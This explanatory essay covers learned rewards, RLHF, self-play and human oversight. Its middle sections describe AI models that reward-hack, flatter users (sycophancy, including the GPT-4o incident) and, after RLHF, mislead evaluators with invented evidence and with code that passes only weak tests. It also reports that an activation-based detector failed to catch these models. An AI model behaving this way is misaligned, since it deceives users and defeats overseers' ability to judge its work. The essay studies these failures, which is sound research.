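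More human feedback helps, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K, the square of d, is how far the model may move from its starting point. They tested the effect of M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. That is a 500-fold increase, but it raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Collecting new comparisons during training also helps, because they cover the learner's latest behaviour. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

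The true score does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. Errors matter when they favour the behaviour that training selects for. Some failures can also become more common while the true score rises. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained on a learned visual reward succeeded more often, but one kind of failure also became more common, which a test that checks only for falling performance would miss.

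### Right about the comparisons, wrong about the goal

A reward can also pass its tests and still be badly wrong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. The rewards predicted new comparisons almost perfectly, but robots trained on those rewards often failed.

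| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon closer to the mouth therefore also meant moving it further back, and the network learned to reward the backward movement. The robot could earn more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head than by bringing it to the mouth. The accuracy test didn't reveal this error because its comparisons came from the same kind of recordings. The faulty robots averaged 277 on the learned reward but −27 on the true reward, while properly trained robots averaged 124 and 129.

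Errors in the comparisons made the robots perform worse, even though the reward network's accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. Missing information also hurt performance. When the reward network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%.

Recent work tries to give the network more information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds people's reasons to their comparisons, so a robot can learn whether someone preferred a movement for its speed or its smoothness. This significantly reduced the confusion. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model for robots on comparisons that include failed attempts and different tasks, which gives the network more varied examples of failure.

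### What an overseer can see

An overseer can often check the result by watching, for example by seeing whether the tea is in the cup or by looking at a game's score. But people usually learn a reward from demonstrations because they can't write down a good score for the task, so outside games the check may depend on a person's judgment of what they see.

The reasons for the improvement are harder to follow. Brown and colleagues covered small patches of the screen to see which ones changed the learned reward. In Breakout the reward depended mostly on the remaining bricks, which makes sense. In Q*bert it depended on various stairs, and the researchers could not explain why.

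Failures are hardest to notice where the learner goes beyond the demonstrations, because the learned reward is least reliable there. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, tried to detect such failures by generating many possible rewards that fit the same rankings. In Beam Rider, a player that did nothing had a true score of zero, but its average predicted return was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four real players. A cautious estimate of its return, set so that 95% of the possible rewards predicted a higher value, gave a clear warning at −1,557.

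In Breakout, the same warning applied to the wrong player. A player with a true score of 401 had a cautious estimate of −370, while one that never released the ball had an estimate of 1. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about play as good as the first player's. The researchers then added one recording of each player, ranking the good one first and the idle one last. This changed the estimates to 289 and −13.5, but it required someone to judge which player was better.

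## How can people train skills they can judge but not perform?

Some skills have no demonstrations to rank because nobody can perform them. No human body moves like a one-legged robot, and few people could make one do a backflip by controlling its joints directly. But someone who watches two short clips of the robot can usually tell which looks more like a backflip. Researchers can train the robot using only human comparisons like this one, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers widely use RLHF to turn language models into assistants.

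### From choices to behaviour

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work on much harder tasks than earlier researchers had tried. It has four steps:

1. The learner produces samples, such as attempts at a movement or answers to a question.
2. A labeler compares two samples and chooses the better one.
3. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the samples that labelers choose.
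4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the learner so that its samples score higher.

The learner's new samples then go back to the labelers. In these experiments, each sample was a clip of one or two seconds, and labelers usually took three to five seconds to compare a pair. They could also call the two clips equal or skip a pair they couldn't compare.

The reward model used the same formula as T-REX, with an allowance for carelessness. Christiano and colleagues assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time:

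P(labeler chooses clip 1) = 0.9 × exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) + 0.05

The estimate stays below 95% no matter how much better clip 1 is, so the penalty for any one comparison never exceeds −log 0.05, or about 3. This keeps a single mistake on an obvious pair from distorting the reward very much.

The researchers used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. They made 900 comparisons themselves, which took less than an hour of human time, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The task had no score, so the evidence of success is a video. On eight simulated robot tasks that did have a score, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the score itself.

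Training on human judgments sometimes worked better than training on the game's score. In the driving game Enduro, a learner that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it has little success to learn from. Labelers rewarded any progress towards passing, and the learner trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score with a similar algorithm. In Q*bert, however, the learner trained on human choices failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

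Labelers also have to keep judging as the learner changes. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of early play and had learned only part of the goal.

The clips and the reward model must also contain the information that the judgment depends on. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the robot Hopper learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed, because a single moment doesn't show how many times the robot has turned.

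### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a language task, summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers first trained a language model to imitate short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labelers then compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices. They then trained a summarizer to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. They penalized the summarizer for departing too far from the imitation model, to keep it from producing text unlike anything the reward model had seen.

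People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the writers, the figure was 43%. The models trained on human judgments wrote longer summaries, which partly explained their success, but people still preferred those from a version with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length. Labelers gave 45% of that version's summaries the top score for overall quality, compared with 23% of the human ones.

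The model's teachers were ordinary Reddit users, so outperforming them doesn't establish that it could outperform a professional editor. Stiennon and colleagues also could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries, so it's unclear how well a model trained to imitate better writers would have done.

The labelers needed teaching too, because labelers in an earlier project had approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labelers detailed instructions, practice comparisons with immediate feedback and a chat room for questions, and dismissed the worst performers.

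### How a reward model can outperform its labelers

Suppose each labeler chooses the better of two summaries 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. As in the earlier voting examples, a majority vote removes most of these errors. With 25 labelers, the majority is right 98% of the time.

Developers often collect only one opinion on each pair, as Stiennon and colleagues usually did, and leave the reward model to combine opinions across pairs. Imagine thousands of pairs in which one summary includes the writer's main question and the other leaves it out. Labelers choose the fuller summary 70% of the time, so the reward model learns to estimate a 70% chance that they will. That corresponds to a difference in reward of

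log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Any difference above zero puts the two summaries in the right order. The reward model can therefore rank almost every such pair correctly, even though each labeler gets three in ten wrong. An overseer who tests it against new human choices will still see only about 70% agreement, because the labelers make mistakes that the reward model doesn't.

Real labelers fall somewhat short of this ideal. On pairs that several of Stiennon's labelers had judged, one labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time. If the labelers' errors were independent and the researchers were always right, the majority would have agreed with the researchers 81% of the time. Either the labelers shared some mistakes or the researchers made some of their own. On one set of comparisons, two researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

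Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that working conditions might create shared errors, and they propose ways to test this. For example, if many labelers spend long periods under stress, their choices might shift in the same direction, and averaging would preserve the shift. The effect would be hard to find in existing data because comparison datasets usually contain no record of a labeler's workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

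Now suppose that one pair in ten sets a plain correct answer against a persuasive wrong one, and that labelers choose the wrong one 70% of the time. Each labeler is right on

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of all pairs. With enough comparisons, the reward model is right on 90% and beats every labeler, but it gets all the persuasive pairs wrong, just as the majority did on the capital of Australia.

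Reinforcement learning then amplifies this error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of the training, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

and β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose the language model originally gives the persuasive wrong answer to a question 20% of the time and the plain correct one 80% of the time. The reward difference of 0.85 raises the share of wrong answers to 37% when β is 1, 76% when β is 3 and 95% when β is 5. The labelers' moderate preference has become the model's almost invariable answer. Meanwhile, the same training removes ordinary mistakes on the other questions, so the model's ratings improve on both.

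Shapira and colleagues proved that, in this idealised training, an unwanted behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in the original model's high-reward answers. The effect nearly disappears if the original model almost always answers correctly, so a model that is already accurate on a subject is partly protected from its labelers' mistakes about that subject.

### Do human ratings teach flattery?

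Many labelers might share a preference for answers that agree with the user. Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean an assistant's tendency to flatter users or to agree with them when it should correct them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 human comparisons of assistants' answers. They had a language model describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and calculated how well each feature predicted the labeler's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and labelers also favored truthful answers.

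Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and a persuasive answer that agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's AI assistant, scored the persuasive wrong answer higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had told a model to write the wrong answers and had selected the most convincing of 4,096 attempts, and because the crowd workers could not check facts online.

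Some kinds of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained against that reward model with reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed. Using the same reward model to choose the best of several answers made two kinds of sycophancy less common.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar mixture in public reward models. For each question where a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Selecting high-reward answers made a language model agree with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others.

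The reward may favour correction even when labelers prefer agreement on most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. The effect of weak training depends on the average of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that labelers choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one. Suppose p is 60% in nine kinds of pair and 1% in a tenth kind, where agreeing would be dangerous. The log-odds add up to 3.65 − 4.60 = −0.95, so the reward favours correction on average.

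An assistant should also agree with a user who is right, so a simple count of agreeing answers can't separate this from agreement with a user who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases in three large sets of human comparisons. They measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

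| Dataset | Who compared the answers | All claims | True factual claims | False moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and ties were the most common result in every dataset. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users when they were right. These results count against the simple explanation that models flatter because people generally reward flattery. The figures depend on grading by a language model, which matched human judgments on about 92% of test examples.

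Chatbot Arena is the clearest exception. Its users judge answers to their own questions, which fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt. But the datasets also differ in their questions and models, so comparing them can't establish whether the conjecture is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model may learn a general link between agreement and reward even from comparisons in which agreement was mostly appropriate.

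Some flattery has other causes. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

### When training makes answers harder to judge

Flattery takes advantage of what users already believe. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated the broader danger that training on human approval might make all kinds of wrong answers more convincing. They had people judge answers that a model gave before and after this training, without telling them which version had produced each one.

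In the first task, 35 evaluators judged answers to questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Most said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Readers without a time limit had already established the correct answers. In the second task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote. Each task used 250 questions, and participants earned more for correct judgments.

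For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and another on a general reward learned from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, after noticing in a pilot study that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

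| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The students who checked programs put in slightly more effort after the models were trained, spending 558 seconds on each program instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests.

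The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

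As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards only for correct answers and programs that passed every test. People then judged the models' answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than in the main experiment. On the reading task, training had not rewarded the explanations for being persuasive. They were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

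Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the reading experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The training code had also cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Because of these two problems, the training could teach the model only to make its answers sound right.

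Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, a newer language model and the full passages. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The critics then kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so part of the original result may have depended on the older model or its prompts. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

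Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many developers' training software cuts long texts short, and that real judges with little time can't check a long source either. The critics also found cut-off problem descriptions in the programming task, but wrote in the same post that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

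The evaluators' errors were real, whatever caused them, but there is dispute about how often ordinary training would produce the same result. The reading experiment is weak evidence about what happens when a developer gives the reward model everything it needs to recognise a correct answer. It is stronger evidence about tasks where the judges themselves can't tell what is correct, because they can then reward little besides persuasiveness. The models and reward models in these experiments are also far weaker than those of late 2026, and there is little public evidence about how accurately labelers judge the output of current models.

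### When human judgment is the target

An overseer can check a backflip by watching it, because looking right to a careful viewer is most of the goal. But a claim about a long document can look right and be false. To check it, the overseer needs evidence that the training didn't optimise against, such as the judgment of a reader with unlimited time or the results of hidden tests. More quick human ratings would mainly measure how well the model had learned to get high ratings.

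Relying on the model's explanation is no safer if people rated that explanation during training. Training then selects for explanations that convince, whether the answers they support are right or wrong. The control models' explanations were weaker and less polished, which at least left evaluators appropriately unsure.

Failures are hard to notice because the usual warning sign, a drop in approval, may never appear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it said the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal.

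According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's tests before release failed to stop a model that flattered its users. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but good ratings from a trial with users persuaded OpenAI to launch it. The public noticed within days because the flattery was obvious. A persuasive wrong answer has no such obvious sign, and an automatic detector may not help. Wen and colleagues tried one that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing when the model had learned to write programs that pass human inspection.

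## How does self-play exceed human skill, and can people follow the result?

A reward learned from human judgments reflects the judges' mistakes. A board game doesn't need such a reward because its rules determine who won. In *self-play*, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, as often as its computer allows. Samuel's checkers program learned this way with some human guidance, and later programs needed less guidance.

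### Learning backgammon without a teacher

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compares two backgammon programs that Tesauro wrote. The older one, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. The newer one, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself.

TD-Gammon's neural network estimated each side's chances in a position. As in Samuel's program, later estimates corrected earlier ones, and the real result corrected the last estimate of each game. The network made random moves at first, so its first games could last thousands of turns instead of the usual 50 or 60. But the dice and the forward movement of the pieces brought nearly every game to an end, which gave the network a result to learn from.

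After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added the features he had designed for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade, and the new program became far stronger than the old one. Human knowledge still helped describe the board, but the program didn't learn by copying human play.

TD-Gammon came close to the best humans without clearly passing them. Its first version lost 13 points over 51 games against top players, and a later one lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought it judged complicated positions far better than he did but played some simple ones worse.

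TD-Gammon also corrected a mistake that nearly all experts shared. For 30 years, they had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong position quickly. Its analysis rated a different move higher. A few top players tried that move and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from competition. Training a program to imitate the experts, or taking a vote among them, would have preserved the mistake.

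### AlphaGo Zero, step by step

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it with a random network and the rules of Go, and repeated a loop:

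1. For each position, the network produces a probability for every move and a value, which estimates the result from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).
2. A tree search uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and produces improved move probabilities.
3. The program picks its move using those probabilities. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
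4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's and its value closer to the actual result. The new network then guides the next round of games.

The search has to divide its effort between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. At each position, it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it.

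Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. At first A's bonus, U, is six times as large as C's. After the search has tried A five times, A's bonus has shrunk to 0.6 / 6 = 0.1, the same as C's, so the search tries C unless A's results are better. If C then leads to strong positions, its average rises and the search keeps returning to it. By the end, the search might have tried A 400 times, B 160 times and C 1,040 times. Dividing by the total of 1,600 gives new probabilities of 25%, 10% and 65%.

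Training then reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the game's result for the player to move, v is the network's value, πₐ is the search's probability for move a and pₐ is the network's. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second is 1.74 in this example and falls to 0.86 once the network's probabilities match the search's. The network has then learned to suggest C immediately, and the next search can start from that better suggestion.

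Search improves on the network because it applies the network's judgment to positions a few moves later, when it may be clearer which stones will survive. The fully trained network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

### Why human skill sets no limit

An imitation learner's targets come from its teachers and don't improve, however long it trains. In AlphaGo Zero's loop, the targets come from a search that uses the latest network, so a better network produces better targets. The opponent improves at the same rate, so it remains a serious test. The result of each game is correct even when no human could have played it. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Network size, computing power and, ultimately, perfect play still limit it. The loop also doesn't guarantee progress. Earlier research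 had led people to expect that such a program might cycle without improving or forget what it had learned, but this one improved smoothly.

A comparison between two networks of the same design gives the clearest evidence that human examples can hold a learner back. Silver and colleagues trained one through self-play and the other to predict expert moves from a collection of human games. The network trained on human games started out stronger and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught one beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

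After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same match conditions. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games, and the researchers rated it against earlier programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage means about a 75% chance of winning.

| Program | Use of human games | Elo rating |
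|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

The 100–0 score overstates the harm done by human examples, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 rating points. Master is a fairer comparison because it used the newer algorithm and design with human games and hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11, close to the 87% win rate expected from their ratings.

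People are much further behind. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest rating any human has reached at no more than 3,900. If both ratings were on the same scale, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Researchers can measure a rating as high as AlphaGo Zero's only by having programs play each other, because when a person loses every game, the results don't show how large the gap is.

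### A winning move without a reason

Anyone who knows the rules can check who won a game of Go, but judging a single move is much harder. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. The program can output how often its search tried a move and how highly the network rated the positions that followed, but people can't tell from either number what the move does.

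Backgammon players can use a *rollout* to check a move they don't understand. A computer plays out the position thousands of times with different dice and counts the results. At the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, made an obvious-looking move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated another move higher, and its rollout showed that move ahead by nearly a tenth of a point per game. Most experts accepted the result, although TD-Gammon had played both sides in the rollout games. For opening moves, human tournaments gave separate evidence that the program was right.

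An overseer can't assume that a program this strong learned the basics first. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use and later played new ones more often. But it mastered "ladders" only late in training, although human beginners learn these chains of captures early.

### Teaching the machine's ideas to champions

People may be able to learn some of the missing reasons. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such reasons in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a similar way.

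They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, the long list of numbers it computes for each position. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for the simplest direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the internal activity along the chosen line and z⁻ the activity along a rejected one. Such a direction might correspond to a plan that the chosen line advances. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

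Most of these directions were useless for teaching people because they matched familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers tested whether examples of each concept helped an earlier version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

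Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
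| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square, while AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where a pawn could drive it back to that same square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so although the detour seems to waste a move, White can give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. The sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had stayed where it was. A strong player can follow the whole plan once someone points out the pawn's advance.

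The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because only four grandmasters took part. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program and don't establish that anyone understood the move in the same way. Even after studying, the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles. The researchers could not be sure that their descriptions captured the concepts.

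### Did Go players get better?

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looked for learning on a much larger scale, in 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The researchers compared each move with the best choice of KataGo, a freely available program stronger than any human. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017.

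Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, a move that first departed from a known sequence scored 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves did. Afterwards, it scored only about 0.09 points lower.

Memorization explains only part of the players' improvement. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although almost every game has reached a new sequence by move 21. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that suggests the same conclusion. Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

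However, the program that graded the players' moves was similar to those they had studied. If KataGo and similar programs share a mistaken preference, a player who adopts it will appear to improve. The study also covered only the first 60 moves of each game. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) followed professional games up to 2026 and found that players now leave more fights unresolved at once, as strong programs do. This trend began around 2008, before AlphaGo, and players still make more errors as unresolved fights accumulate. They have adopted some of the programs' style without gaining all the skill needed to manage it.

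### A weakness that self-play missed

Tesauro warned in 1995 that a program learning by self-play might explore only a small part of a game and settle on a terrible strategy that works when it plays against itself. Backgammon's dice force players to vary their games, but Go has no dice. AlphaGo Zero's successors became far better than people but still had a weakness of this kind.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

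Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. It won against KataGo by leading it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then capturing the group, because KataGo failed to detect that the group was in danger. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture, so an overseer who relied on it would have had almost no warning.

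People could follow this failure much better than most of KataGo's good moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win. Other people repeated the result against several other leading programs.

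Self-play probably missed the weakness because both players had it. The rules score every game correctly, but they can score only games that take place. If neither copy of a program recognises that a ring is in danger, neither tries to capture it, so neither loses a game because of the misjudgment. In this respect, a program and its copy are like two labelers who make exactly the same mistakes.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

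- **Practice with known examples.** KataGo's developer had begun to include the dangerous positions in its training in December 2022. The resulting programs beat the original adversary, but a new one won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained a program against an adversary, trained the adversary to beat the improved program, and did this for nine rounds. The final program beat the earlier attacks nearly every time. A new adversary that used less than 5% of the program's training computation still won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move.
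- **A different kind of network.** The known programs with the weakness all used the same broad type of network, so the researchers built one with a transformer instead. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it was just short of superhuman strength and had the same weakness.

The defences made some attacks harder, especially when the program searched more deeply. But most of the successful new adversaries still used a ring, with differences that a human defender would barely notice. A novice who has had the danger explained will recognise it in other shapes, whereas the programs seem to have learned each version separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since playing one opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat.

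In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, starting each game with two extra stones. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, put his advantage at the start of the last game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won that game by 11.5 points, so KataGo had recovered about seven. The match shows that the best human can now protect a large lead against KataGo, which is a much smaller achievement than beating it on equal terms. It gives little evidence about whether anyone has fixed the ring weakness.

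### From games to tasks without rules

Someone overseeing a Go program can always check who won. A single move is harder to check, because the most reliable method is to have strong programs play on from it, and those programs may make the same mistake. People can sometimes follow the reasons behind a program's moves, as the chess champions showed, but that took a research project and some of the best players in the world, and it covered only a small selection of ideas.

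People have to look for a failure to notice it. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to analyse their games, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Players' respect for the program may have helped to hide the weakness. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on Shin's second game, when an AI leaves an endangered group undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has a reply ready. That assumption is usually sensible, but in the ring positions it would lead a player to overlook a winning capture.

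Few tasks outside games offer such good conditions. Tesauro pointed out that a computer can simulate a whole board game and produce unlimited experience, whereas a program that learns to trade has only a limited record of past prices. Silver and Hassabis hoped to apply similar methods to "structured problems" such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Mathematical proofs and computer programs are closer to games, because software can check many of the answers and language models can generate their own practice tasks. But no fixed rules determine whether a company's strategy or a new school curriculum has succeeded. If developers build a simulator to judge success, the learner may exploit the simulator's errors, as it can exploit errors in a learned reward.

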